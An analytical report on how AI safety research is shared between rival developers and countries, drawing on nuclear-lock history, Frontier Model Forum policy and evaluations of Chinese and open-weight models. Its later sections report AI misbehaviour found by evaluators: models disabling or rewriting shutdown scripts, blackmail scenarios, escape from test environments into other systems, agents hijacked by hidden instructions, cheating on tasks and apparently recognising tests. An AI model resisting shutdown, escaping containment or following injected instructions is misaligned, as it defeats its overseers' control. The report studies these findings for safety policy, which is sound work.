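Permissive action links are a closer parallel to sharing AI safety research with a rival country than a database shared by drug companies, which do not threaten one another. These coded locks stop anyone from arming a nuclear weapon without authorisation from above. In June 1962 President Kennedy ordered them for American weapons stationed with NATO forces in Europe. His officials wanted the Soviet Union to use them too, because an unauthorised Soviet launch could have hit the United States or its allies. That December John McNaughton, the general counsel of the Defense Department, discussed the locks in a public speech at an arms control symposium in Michigan, hoping the Soviet government would take notice.

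McNaughton gave away the idea of the locks and the reasons for them, but no circuit designs, codes or details of how a lock connects to the inside of a warhead. The Soviet Union had capable weapons engineers who could design a lock once their leaders wanted one. It later fitted locks to its weapons, but nobody has established how much this owed to American hints. Soviet leaders had their own reasons to keep tight control of nuclear weapons.

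In *Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding compares this episode with later American dealings with China, Pakistan and Russia. Ding argues that what a country will share depends partly on the nature of the technology. A country can share a simple safety device by describing the idea, but a complex one depends on tacit knowledge, the skills that people learn through practice and can't fully write down. Engineers from both sides have to work together closely to pass on those skills, and each side risks revealing how its weapons work.

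The early locks were fairly simple, some little more than sturdy combination locks. By the 1990s American designers were building them deep into the warhead, where they interacted with its other safety features, so explaining how to build them would have meant discussing warhead design. The United States did not provide the technology to China that decade. But American and Chinese weapons laboratories cooperated on protecting and accounting for nuclear material, and in 1998 they held a joint demonstration in Beijing. That work ended soon afterwards amid American accusations of Chinese espionage.

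Pakistan received a similar mixture of help and refusal. The *New York Times* reported in 2007 that the United States had spent almost $100 million since 2001 helping to secure Pakistan's arsenal, with equipment such as helicopters, night-vision goggles and nuclear detectors. The United States withheld its weapon locks, and Pakistani officials were wary of them too, because a lock designed by Americans might contain a hidden way to disable the weapon. Recipients of a safety device have to trust its supplier, which is difficult when they can't fully inspect the device.

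Cooperation went furthest with Russia. After the Soviet Union broke up, the United States paid for safer railway wagons and protective covers for transporting warheads, and for better security where Russia stored its nuclear material. In 1994 the two governments agreed to exchange information on warhead safety and security. Scientists from their weapons laboratories visited one another repeatedly and built working relationships that let them share practical knowledge without discussing weapon designs. Most of this happened when relations were unusually good and Russia was short of money.

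In all these cases, the United States shared general principles and protective equipment more readily than anything close to the weapon itself. If AI follows the same pattern, a developer might tell a foreign rival that a type of attack exists, and perhaps how to test for it, but not how its own model detects the attack. A rival with strong engineers may get most of what it needs from the general idea, but a weaker one would need the practical help that governments are least willing to allow.

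Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests a compromise of this kind for the United States and China, in which the two sides could discuss broader approaches to AI testing if direct technical exchanges seem too risky. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), a Safe AI Forum paper with authors from both countries, draws on past cooperation to examine how each country could check that the other was keeping its safety commitments. It describes three approaches, based on oversight, on proofs and on the infrastructure that AI runs on, and discusses how to develop checking methods that both sides trust. Pakistan lacked that trust in American locks. Developing the methods jointly would give engineers on both sides a chance to understand how they work.

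Nuclear assistance has also raised the problem of risk compensation. If a country knows that others will help make its weapons safe, acquiring them becomes less dangerous, and reliable locks may encourage it to keep weapons ready for use. Peter Feaver and Emerson Niou examined this conflict between preventing the spread of nuclear weapons and making them safer in *Managing Nuclear Proliferation* (1996). The Soviet Union already had a large arsenal by 1962, so American advice could hardly have influenced its decision to build one. Chinese AI developers are likewise committed to building advanced systems with or without help on safety, though help could still affect how quickly they release them.

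### Differences from AI safety research

The industrial consortia produced knowledge that made their members more money. SEMATECH's research lowered production costs, and the drug companies hoped for new medicines. Outsiders adopted the results for the same reason, and chip makers needed no persuading to buy better machines. A safety method may offer an AI developer no such gain, so outsiders could leave it unused even if it were free. Leakage would then reduce membership less than it might have at SEMATECH, but publication would also do less good.

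The consortium studies counted patents, research spending and market value, all of which can rise while a product becomes more dangerous, and none of the studies measured safety. The nuclear cases are the better guide to safety as a shared interest, because the United States wanted its rival to have secure weapons and expected no payment.

Public money supported all these efforts. Government or charitable funding lowers a member's share of the cost, *c*, which makes leakage easier to tolerate. The Frontier Model Forum's budget comes from members' fees. SEMATECH's survival after 1996 suggests that members will sometimes carry on without a subsidy, but by then it had spent almost a decade proving its value to them.

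Leaks from SEMATECH were also slower. The consortium could delay them by contract, because a machine had to be built and delivered before anyone could use it. An AI safety consortium can hold back a paper or code, but once it is public, everyone can get it at the same time, so any head start has to come entirely before publication.

A lock on a Soviet missile stayed in place because the government that installed it also controlled the missile. Users of an open-weight model can tamper with its safeguards, so safety depends less on the developer's willingness to adopt them, and more on how well they resist tampering, than it did in the nuclear cases.

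The nuclear transfers also went mostly one way, from a country that was ahead in the technology. The Carnegie Endowment warns that the American lead in AI tests and safeguards is "far from guaranteed", and that the next advances could come from China. A consortium of American companies that kept its research from Chinese developers would then have less to offer in exchange for Chinese research.

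## What AI safety bodies publish and what they keep for members

The Frontier Model Forum's documents show which of its results are open to outsiders but reveal little about how much its members share with each other in private.

### Open guidance

By 10 September 2026, the Frontier Model Forum had published 18 issue briefs and five technical reports on its website, where anyone can read them. Most are guides to organising safety work, on topics such as how to classify the tests a model should go through before release, where to set the thresholds for a safety framework, and how to use outside assessors. Several briefs from 2026 cover newer problems, including the security of AI agents and whether people can monitor a model by reading the reasoning it writes out.

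Members lose little when competitors read this guidance. A shared classification becomes more useful as more developers adopt it, because their test results become easier to compare. In the industrial models, by contrast, every leak helped a competitor at the members' expense.

Much of what outsiders can read for free comes from sources other than the Forum. Anthropic has published several jailbreaks it discovered, and OpenAI publishes reports on people who try to misuse its models. Outsiders could read these even if the Forum published nothing, so the Forum's policy controls only part of what they can learn. AI Safety Fund grants also pay for research outside the member companies, which adds to the open material, though grantees hold back some of what they build, such as the prompts on bacterial threats.

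### What only members receive

Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Announces First-Of-Its-Kind Information-Sharing Agreement* lists three kinds of information covered by the members' agreement of March 2025: flaws in models, threats from people trying to break into or manipulate them, and "capabilities of concern", meaning abilities that could cause large-scale harm. For example, if one member finds that its newest model can help with a difficult step in making a weapon, the others can check whether their next models will do the same.

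According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Progress Update* of February 2026, members have since exchanged security vulnerabilities, collections of jailbreaks and improved safety protocols. They have also used the agreement to write guidance and build test sets for dual-use prompts, which are questions that either a legitimate researcher or an attacker might ask.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026) lists nine permitted uses for information that members share, all related to safety or security. A member may train its model to resist a jailbreak that a rival reported, or add the jailbreak to its own tests, but it may not use the rival's information to build a better product. Readers of a public paper accept no such limits. A private agreement may therefore let companies share methods they consider too commercially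 valuable to publish, if they trust one another to keep to the terms.

The brief credits this sharing with "concrete safety and security improvements across member firms" but gives no examples or figures. Felstead (2025) had already noted in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that few details of the arrangement were public. The lack of detail makes it hard for an eligible outsider to judge what it would gain by joining.

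Some of the information members exchange protects their businesses as well as the public. Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026) reports that the three companies use the Forum to share signs that Chinese competitors are breaching their terms of service by training on their models' outputs. Members could hardly share these signs with the companies they suspect, but access to them could give a US developer with the same problem a reason to join, and publishing safety research openly doesn't weaken that reason.

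### Sharing with selected outsiders

The Frontier Model Forum plans to give some non-members material that it considers too sensitive to publish. In its February 2026 update, it said that it intended to try out voluntary information sharing with non-members, "starting with other frontier AI companies".

There is no public sign that this pilot had begun by early September 2026. In May, the Frontier Model Forum still described the expansion as work in progress, and its list of news and publications up to 10 September includes no announcement of a start. The pilot could have begun quietly, but the Forum announced the original agreement on the day it was ready to.

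The pilot could protect more people, but it could also weaken the incentive to join. In the first section's example, with half the research public, a developer that stays out ends up with 5 and a member with 6. If a non-member in the pilot received everything the members share, worth 10, and lost 3 by disclosing as much as they do, it would end up with 7, so the developer would choose the pilot over membership.

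In the symbols used earlier, a developer in the pilot gets *V − d* and a member gets *V + M − c − d*, so the pilot is more attractive whenever the burden of membership, *c*, exceeds its other benefits, *M*. The Forum's fees are small, but *c* should also include the work of meeting its conditions, such as release reviews. A company that found those conditions too demanding could get the warnings through the pilot instead. The Forum would gain another source of information but lose some of its influence over how that company releases models. It could avoid that loss by sharing only urgent warnings with non-members, or by requiring non-members to undergo the same reviews.

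### Exchanges between OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers can also cooperate without a consortium. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's publicly available models, and on 27 August both posted the results on their blogs, according to Bloomberg Law's *Rivals OpenAI, Anthropic Team Up for Research on AI Model Safety* (2025). They aimed to find problems that each company's own tests might have missed.

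Anthropic tested whether OpenAI's models flattered users, tried to preserve themselves, helped with misuse or could undermine safety tests and human oversight. Engadget's *OpenAI and Anthropic conducted safety evaluations of each other's AI systems* reports that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini did about as well as Anthropic's own models. The evaluations revealed flaws in both companies' models and ways to improve future tests. Any developer could read the findings and try similar tests on its own models, so the leakage rate was close to 1, yet both companies thought the work worth doing. Neither had to reveal much, since each tested models that the public could already use.

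In September 2026, The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other's AI* reported that the two companies had come close to a further agreement. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) relays that they had begun drawing up contracts before they abandoned the plan, for reasons that remain unknown.

Ehsan suggests possible reasons. Special access shows a rival where a company's model fails, and the rival could use the model's answers to train a cheaper copy. Legal liability might also matter. If a company released a model after a rival warned it of a danger, people harmed by the model could use the warning as evidence that the company knew. Elon Musk, whose company xAI (also called SpaceXAI) competes with both, said that liability in such a case "would be enormous", although he had proposed a similar scheme.

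The argument about copying is weaker for models already on sale, because any customer can collect their answers. It is stronger if testers get unreleased models or versions without safeguards, but it isn't known whether the abandoned agreement included either. If Ehsan is right, the obstacle was the harm from disclosure (*d* in the inequality) rather than outsiders using the results for free.

Felstead argues that two developers can do closer technical work and make firmer commitments through a direct agreement than through a body like the Forum, but that fear of antitrust action, even where unfounded, may deter them. OpenAI appears less worried. Its policy chief, Chris Lehane, said in September 2026 that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google on safety for several weeks and did not need an antitrust waiver, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI Says It's Working With Anthropic,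 Google on AI Safety* (2026).

### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which uses the administration's preferred name for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control that each company agreed to set up:

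1. Internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, during training and after release.
2. An internal team that checks whether those controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An outside auditor or evaluator that checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board that receives reports from all of these.

The Accord is voluntary and creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

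The accord's reported terms do not require companies to publish their safety findings or share them with other signatories. The auditors' reports go to each company's own board. The closest provision to a duty to share is an agreement to hold regular meetings on safety standards and good practice, described in Webindia123's *Trump-Tech czars sign "morally binding" accord on super intelligence* (2026). A company could take part in these meetings without revealing any flaws in its models.

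Those meetings could still weaken the incentive to join the Forum. Four of the six signatories are Forum members, though the Forum members Amazon and Microsoft did not sign. The other two signatories, Nvidia and xAI, can now discuss safety standards with most of the leading developers without joining the Forum. If the Accord's meetings produced important standards, a say in the Forum's own standards would be worth less, so *M* would fall for outsiders that had signed the Accord.

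Companies sometimes disclose safety failures without being required to. Before the Accord, Anthropic reported four cases in which its models broke into other organisations' systems after reaching the internet from a test environment, and Meta and OpenAI disclosed incidents of their own. Other developers can learn from such reports, although each company decides how much to reveal.

### Research that also makes models more capable

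Developers' stated policies generally treat safety research differently from research on making models more capable. OpenAI said in its 2018 charter that it expected to publish less as safety and security concerns grew, but that sharing its research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. Anthropic said in 2023 that it generally did not publish work aimed at making models more capable, because it did not want to speed up AI progress.

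Some research belongs in both categories. A method that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can make it both safer and easier to sell. Bostrom's concern that openness could bring competitors too close together applies to publishing such a method.

But members that withhold a method from outsiders usually keep using it themselves. Secrecy then protects their lead without slowing them down, and outsiders can't tell whether they withheld the method for safety or for profit. Ehsan raises a similar concern about cross-testing, which could let two dominant companies certify each other and make it harder for others to enter the market, without making their models much safer. The argument for secrecy would be more convincing if people with no stake in the members' sales decided which results to withhold.

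A company can also publish one part of some results and keep the other. It might publish a test of whether models follow instructions reliably but keep the training method that improves a model's score. Outsiders who ran the test could learn that they had a problem but would have to solve it themselves, which a strong developer could probably do and a weak one might not.

### Research that could help attackers

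Secrecy is easier to justify for a working jailbreak, because attackers could use it before developers fix their models. But a developer outside the coalition can't fix a weakness it never hears about, and attackers may find that weakness on their own.

Invented figures can show how these risks compare. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance of discovering a weakness in an outsider's model at the start of each month. An outsider that learns of the weakness takes three months to repair it, and one that doesn't learn of it leaves it unrepaired. The table shows how long, on average, attackers could exploit the model over two years.

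| What the consortium does | What the outsider does | Months of exposure |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the weakness secret | Never repairs it | 10.5 |
| Publishes it | Repairs it in three months | 3 |
| Publishes it | Never repairs it | 24 |
| Warns the outsider privately | Repairs it in three months | 0.3 |

With these figures, publication is safer than secrecy if the outsider makes the repair within about ten months. It is much worse if nobody makes the repair, which is a particular problem for open-weight models because their developers can't recall copies already in use.

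A private warning gives the best result by far. Even if it leaked to attackers immediately, the outsider would be exposed for only three months, the same as under publication, though members that had not yet repaired their own models would be exposed too. This is a good reason for the Frontier Model Forum to go ahead with its pilot, at least for warnings, despite the possible effect on membership. The Forum already does something similar for its members: when Anthropic was publishing jailbreaks, it helped notify researchers at the other member companies.

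The calculation treats the attack and the defence as a single piece of information, but a consortium can sometimes publish them separately. Developers can use the jailbreak rating scheme to judge how severe an attack is without being given one to copy. A consortium has the weakest case for withholding defensive results of this kind.

### The argument for wide release

According to Felstead, when developers share safety methods and test results, good techniques spread faster, companies avoid repeating one another's work, and the minimum standard of safety rises across the industry. Open publication extends these benefits to developers that no member would have thought of contacting. It also lets independent researchers look for mistakes in a test before many companies rely on it.

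The best argument for keeping information among members is that companies are less candid in public. The Frontier Model Forum warns that information sharing quickly loses its value if participants fear it will lead to regulatory penalties, lawsuits or a loss of competitive advantage. Members might therefore share less if they expected it to be published.

Publishing a larger share of members' research could leave outsiders with less if it made members contribute less. Suppose members would contribute research worth 10 if half of it became public, so outsiders would get 5. If the members planned to publish 80% and therefore contributed only half as much, the total would be worth 5 and outsiders would get 4.

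This reply applies mainly to information about a company's own failures. A developer can publish a new way to test models without revealing how badly its own model did. A consortium could therefore publish methods routinely and keep reports of failures confidential, which is close to what the Forum does now.

Test questions are an exception, because if developers train their models on published questions, even by accident, a good score no longer shows that a model is safe. A consortium can publish a few sample questions and an explanation of how it built the test, and let outside developers run the full test on their models without seeing the questions in advance. Few outsiders could then complain that secrecy kept them from checking their models.

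### Warnings between governments

Chinese developers are unlikely to join a members' exchange partly meant to catch Chinese companies copying American models. In September 2026, three US government agencies formally accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and Alibaba, of such copying, and China called the accusation "groundless". A government channel could carry at least some warnings.

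Lim and Kok (2026) report in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the United States has proposed an AI safety alert system. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 September 2026 that the system would cover AI incidents that could threaten national security, but he did not explain how it would work. The US and Chinese governments planned to continue their talks on AI, perhaps two months later.

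Sun Chenghao, a researcher at Tsinghua University, argued that the two countries would not need to trust each other on larger questions first, because the system would rest on weaknesses they share. They could name contacts, agree on how to classify incidents and set up emergency procedures. This would help most in the first hours of a crisis, when one side might mistake an accident for an attack.

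Direct lines between the US and Chinese governments have a discouraging record. In 1999, after American planes accidentally bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade, US officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts. Manoj Harjani, who studies AI governance in Singapore, thought the two sides could easily set up a notification system but questioned whether they would use it effectively. The companies that would probably notice an incident first have no role in the proposal so far.

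Even a system that worked well would pass on very little safety research. The Forum's May 2026 brief distinguishes information sharing, which is continuous and two-way, from incident reporting, which follows a particular event. Bessent's proposal seems closer to incident reporting. Under it, a Chinese developer might learn that an American model had escaped from a test environment, but not how to build a safer model.

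*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, a proposal from the think tank IAPS, goes further by recommending that the two countries agree on definitions, routinely share information about risks and incidents, notify each other of incidents and review them together afterwards. Joint reviews could pass on practical lessons about what failed, which a brief emergency call could not.

Notification could also make companies more cautious about what they tell one another. The Forum's brief warns that companies will share less if sharing might trigger a duty to report to a regulator. A company would have even more reason to hesitate if its confidential warning to another Forum member could reach a foreign government. The two systems would therefore need clear limits on what information passes between them.

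### What a non-member misses

An outsider can read nearly all of the Forum's general guidance and much of its members' own safety research. It does not get early warnings of attacks, the members' collections of jailbreaks, or test sets that the Forum considers too dangerous to publish. It also lacks direct contact with engineers working on the same problems at other companies, a kind of contact that SEMATECH's members found especially useful.

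The value of members-only information varies between outsiders. A large developer can pay its own staff to look for jailbreaks and will probably find many of those the members know about, though later. An open-weight developer could use a collection of jailbreaks to train its model before release. It would gain less from warnings about suspicious accounts, because people can run its models on their own computers without an account.

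Neither the Forum's documents nor the news reports on the Accord and the cross-testing talks quote a developer saying it stayed out because it could get the results without joining. The lack of such a statement is weak evidence against free-riding, since a company would gain nothing by admitting to it. But other plausible reasons to stay out include the Forum's conditions of entry, the risk of revealing weaknesses to competitors, and disagreement about open-weight models.

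The Forum's pilot could help distinguish these explanations. If an eligible company joined the exchange of warnings but still declined membership, it would probably be objecting to the conditions or the cost. If it also refused the exchange, either it feared what it would have to disclose or it was satisfied with what it could already read.

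## How far Chinese and open-weight developers have used published safety research

Chinese developers already use some of the safety methods that American laboratories have published, and they describe how in their models' technical reports. It is less clear how much safer the methods have made those models.

### Training on human preferences

The most widely copied method began as safety research at OpenAI and DeepMind. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train systems towards goals that nobody can write down precisely. The researchers wanted this because a system that pursues a badly written goal may do things its designers never intended. They showed people pairs of short video clips of a simulated robot and asked which was better. They then trained a model to predict these choices and trained the robot to score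 well with that model. The robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 comparisons.

Developers train chatbots in much the same way. People compare two answers to a question, and a reward model learns to give each answer a score *r* such that

*chance that people prefer A to B* = 1 / (1 + *e*<sup>−(*r*<sub>A</sub> − *r*<sub>B</sub>)</sup>).

The chance that a person prefers answer A is 50% if the scores are equal and 88% if A's score is higher by 2. The chatbot is then trained to write answers that score well. Nothing in the formula refers to safety, so the chatbot learns to give whatever kind of answer the people comparing them prefer, whether safe or flattering.

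OpenAI showed in 2022 how much training a model on people's comparisons of answers could improve a product. People preferred the answers of InstructGPT, which was trained this way and had 1.3 billion parameters, to those of GPT-3, which had 175 billion.

Chinese companies soon adopted it. In its January 2024 report on DeepSeek LLM, DeepSeek described training on preferences for both helpful and harmless answers, using a shortcut from Stanford researchers that needs no separate reward model. Of the roughly 1.5 million examples it used to teach the model to follow instructions, 300,000 concerned safety. Four months later, for DeepSeek-V2, the company gave each answer a combined score:

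*total = c₁ × helpfulness + c₂ × safety + c₃ × compliance with fixed rules.*

The weights *c₁*, *c₂* and *c₃* determine how much each part counts. A developer can use this system but set *c₂* so low that safety hardly matters. Adopting it is therefore weak evidence that a model is safer.

Meta had already described a similar split between helpfulness and safety scores in its 2023 report on Llama 2, an open-weight model. Many Chinese laboratories initially built their models on Llama, according to Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI. That gave them good reason to study how Meta trained it, but it doesn't prove that DeepSeek took the idea from Meta.

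Zhipu, the Beijing company also known as Z.ai, described its experience with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *ChatGLM-RLHF* (2024). The model trained this way won on average 15% more comparisons in Chinese-language tasks than a version without preference training. The comparisons measured how much people liked the answers, and the result shows why a company would want to use RLHF even if it had no interest in safety.

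### Constitutional AI

Collecting human comparisons is slow, and people have to read a lot of unpleasant text to judge harmful answers. Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022), in *Constitutional AI*, replaced much of this work with a model's own judgements. The researchers, at Anthropic, wrote a list of principles and trained a model in two stages:

1. The model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer in the light of a principle and rewrites it. It then trains on the rewritten answers.
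2. The model compares pairs of answers and picks the one that better fits a principle. These choices replace human judgements about harm in the preference training described above.

DeepSeek said in its December 2024 report on DeepSeek-V3 that it had used constitutional AI to train the model. It used the method for open-ended questions, whose answers it could not check automatically as it often could in mathematics and code. The model judged answers by voting, and DeepSeek used the votes as feedback. The company reported that this greatly improved the model's results in "subjective evaluations", where a judge rates the quality of an answer, but it did not report an effect on harmful behaviour.

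Alibaba used the idea more directly for safety. In its 2024 report on Qwen2, the company described compiling principles on matters "such as safety and values", some to follow and some to avoid. It then had models write answers that kept to the principles and answers that broke them, and trained on both.

Moonshot AI described a related technique in its 2025 report on Kimi K2, in which the model compared its own answers against written criteria to guide further training. Moonshot listed safety among the qualities it wanted to improve, but most of the published criteria concern style and quality. One forbids opening an answer with praise for the user. Moonshot acknowledged that its criteria might favour confident-sounding answers even when the question is ambiguous, which could make a model less honest about what it doesn't know.

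### Safety or a better product

These reports suggest that both methods spread mainly because they made models more useful, and that developers added safety goals to training they already wanted to do. Chinese companies would probably have adopted preference training even if none of them had cared about accidents. They could still use it to make models safer with little extra effort, so publishing the research may have improved safety even among developers who read it for other reasons.

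At least one company has released the safer version of a model even though safety training lowered its score on a test. DeepSeek reported in January 2025 that its reasoning model R1 answered 63.7% of questions correctly on a Chinese test of factual knowledge. It said R1 would have scored over 70% without safety training, which made the model refuse some of the questions.

"Safety" in these reports sometimes means something different from what it means to the Frontier Model Forum. China's rules for public AI services, in force since August 2023, require content to reflect "core socialist values", so a company may train a model to refuse political questions to obey the law. A model that reliably refuses those questions could still help someone attack a computer network.

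The same difference appears in the tests that officials design. Chen (2026) reported in *China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks* that a research centre under China's industry ministry was recruiting companies to help build a benchmark covering 31 risks in five categories. Those numbers match those in a 2024 Chinese standard for AI services, whose list of risks starts with violations of core socialist values. The planned benchmark also covers privacy, fairness and resistance to jailbreaks, so published research on jailbreaks could help its designers.

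It is also difficult to tell how much of a model's safe behaviour came from published papers, because a model trained on another model's answers may copy its refusals. In a disclosure quoted in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, DeepSeek acknowledged that some web pages in V3's training data contained many answers written by OpenAI's models, but said it had not deliberately added such answers in the last phase of that training.

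The use of published safety tests is easier to trace than the use of published training methods. DeepSeek's fuller account of R1, published in *Nature* in September 2025, compared the model with others on several safety tests, including a collection of hostile prompts from Anthropic. Chinese evaluators now also use tests that American researchers designed for AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks with little supervision. One of these, Anthropic's *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), gives a model a chance to blackmail someone who plans to replace it. Another, from the non-profit Palisade Research, checks whether a model sabotages a script meant to shut it down.

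### Few published test results

DeepSeek published R1's safety results eight months after releasing the model, and most Chinese models have no published safety results. The research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released between 2021 and 15 September 2026 by nine companies: Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, StepFun, Tencent and Z.ai. According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), only 31 of these models had a safety result that SemiAnalysis could match to a specific model. Nine of the 31, or about 1% of all the models reviewed, had a result available by launch. SemiAnalysis found no safety disclosure of any kind for 813 models.

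These numbers measure disclosure, and the companies may have run many tests privately. Chinese rules require certain checks before a public service launches, so some testing almost certainly happened. But outsiders can't tell whether private tests covered dangerous abilities or only forbidden content, and other developers can't learn from them.

Counting releases also gives minor models the same weight as flagship ones, even though a company has less reason to publish a long safety report for a small variant. The figures would be more informative beside the same count for American companies. Still, they show how rarely people choosing among these models could compare their safety before using them.

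Several companies changed their practices in the following weeks. Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, reports that Tencent published an 81-page system card for its new model, Hy4. A system card describes a model's abilities and risks, and Tencent's was the first from a major Chinese company to include independent evaluations of the most serious risks. Z.ai reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its parameters in stages, and DeepSeek paid for an outside assessment of its V4 Pro.

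Thorbecke attributes the change to debate abroad and growing pressure at home, where officials plan a law covering AI from development to use. China's AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0, published in September 2026, also covers loss of human control. The companies could have read American work on that danger years earlier, but their reason to act on it seems to have changed in 2026.

### What outside evaluations found

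In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a government body that tests AI models, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones. It found that DeepSeek's models were far easier to hijack, which means making an agent abandon its task by hiding instructions in material it reads, such as an email. Agents using DeepSeek's most secure model were on average 12 times as likely to follow such instructions as agents using the leading American models.

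The gap was also large for ordinary misuse. When testers added publicly known jailbreak prompts to harmful requests, DeepSeek's models complied in 95% to 100% of tests and the American models in 5% to 12%, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*. Published research should help most with tasks like defending against publicly known jailbreaks. DeepSeek had plenty of skilled engineers, so an inability to use that research is unlikely to explain the result.

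Open release alone doesn't account for the gap in compliance rates between DeepSeek's models and the American models in CAISI's comparison. The American group included gpt-oss, which OpenAI released for download, and it too had a much lower compliance rate than DeepSeek's models. The comparison may still be somewhat unfair to DeepSeek, because the evaluators ran its models from the downloaded parameters, while GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4 are available only through services whose owners can add filters.

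CAISI's later evaluation of Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was more mixed. CAISI found that the model's safeguards let it help agents develop cyberattacks and blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than the safeguards of American models did. It also found that GLM-5.2 may be more resistant to jailbreaking and hijacking than the other Chinese open-weight models it was compared with. Chinese developers therefore differ from one another, and a 2025 result for DeepSeek is a poor guide to what Z.ai did later.

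Other government evaluations measured what Chinese models could do rather than whether they would refuse. Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation* reports that CAISI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 and judged it about eight months behind the best American models. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) describes tests of a Moonshot model, including turning a known software flaw into a working attack. Kimi K3 scored 32.2% overall, against an average of 76.2% for the top American models, according to Shen's *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (2026).

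A low score of this kind makes a model less dangerous for now, but it isn't evidence that the developer used any safety research. If Moonshot's next model caught up, the danger would rise unless its safeguards improved too.

Some commenters on the technology forum Hacker News argued that CAISI's settings understated what V4 Pro could do with better supporting software, according to Doolpa's *NIST CAISI Evaluation Lands* (2026). If they are right, the model could be more dangerous than the evaluation implies. CAISI chose its benchmarks before seeing any results, so it couldn't have picked only unflattering ones, but its settings could still have understated the model's abilities. CAISI also found weaker results on several tests that DeepSeek had left out of its own report.

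CAISI's stated role includes securing American leadership in AI, so it is not a neutral judge of Chinese competitors. Evaluations by Chinese organisations are therefore useful, and two from late 2026 also found progress and serious weaknesses.

The first came from Fangcun AI, a Beijing group whose core members come from Tsinghua University. It ran 34 evaluations on DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, without funding or special access from DeepSeek. AsiaOne's *DeepSeek AI model shows safety gaps in independent tests* (2026) reports that the model did better than earlier V4 versions in several areas, including blackmail scenarios. But when warned that shutdown was imminent, it disabled the shutdown software in 39% of tests. The rate fell to 2% when it was explicitly instructed to allow shutdown.

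A month later, Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026) gave the results of the assessment DeepSeek had paid for. Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, agreed its fee in advance, and DeepSeek could not revise or veto the findings. The model was substantially safer than the version released in April, but its safety scores fell by roughly 40 to 65 points out of 100 when attackers adapted their jailbreaks to its responses.

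Both groups noticed that DeepSeek's models often seemed to recognise that they were being tested. Concordia AI saw this especially often with the published tests for blackmail and resistance to shutdown. The models' training data may have included descriptions of these tests, so the real rates of dangerous behaviour could be higher than the evaluators measured.

### Forum members and outsiders

The Future of Life Institute, a US non-profit that campaigns for tighter control of AI, has independent experts grade companies on their safety practices. Its *AI Safety Index* of December 2025 covered four members of the Frontier Model Forum and four non-members.

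| Company | Forum member | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | yes | C+ |
| OpenAI | yes | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | yes | C |
| Meta | yes | D |
| xAI | no | D |
| Z.ai | no | D |
| DeepSeek | no | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | no | D− |

The three companies with the highest grades were all Forum members, but Meta, also a member, scored no higher than three of the four non-members. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google already had large safety teams when they founded the Forum, so their grades are weak evidence of what membership contributes. The index also rewards disclosure, so a company that tests privately is at a disadvantage.

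Tests of the models themselves also show large differences within the Forum, so even companies in the same consortium evidently don't apply safety research equally well. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, run by the US AI testing company Gray Swan, measures how often agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. The rate was 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 18.6% for Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen.

Gray Swan also runs public competitions in which people try to break models' safeguards. In a November 2026 contest, the easiest of 24 models to break was Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, from Nvidia, which is outside the Forum. Attempts succeeded 11.4% of the time, compared with 0.3% for OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Terra, the hardest to break. Nvidia is a wealthy American company that can read the Forum's publications, so weak safeguards are not specific to Chinese developers.

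### Safeguards for downloadable models

An open-weight developer can use only part of the published research on safeguards. A company that runs its own model can add filters, separate programs that check what users ask and what the model answers. But someone who downloads an open-weight model gets none of this protection unless they install their own filters.

Concordia AI tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with and without such guardrails. Whoever runs the model decides whether to use them. The guardrails raised its safety scores under attack by between 18 and 47 points, with the largest gain in biology. In relevant cases, the model rewrote a script meant to shut it down 12% of the time with guardrails and 40% of the time without them.

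DeepSeek had described the same weakness in its 2025 article in *Nature*. It rated R1's safety as moderate on its own, about level with the May 2024 version of OpenAI's GPT-4o, and much better with the company's risk control system. It also warned that further training could compromise the protections inside a public model.

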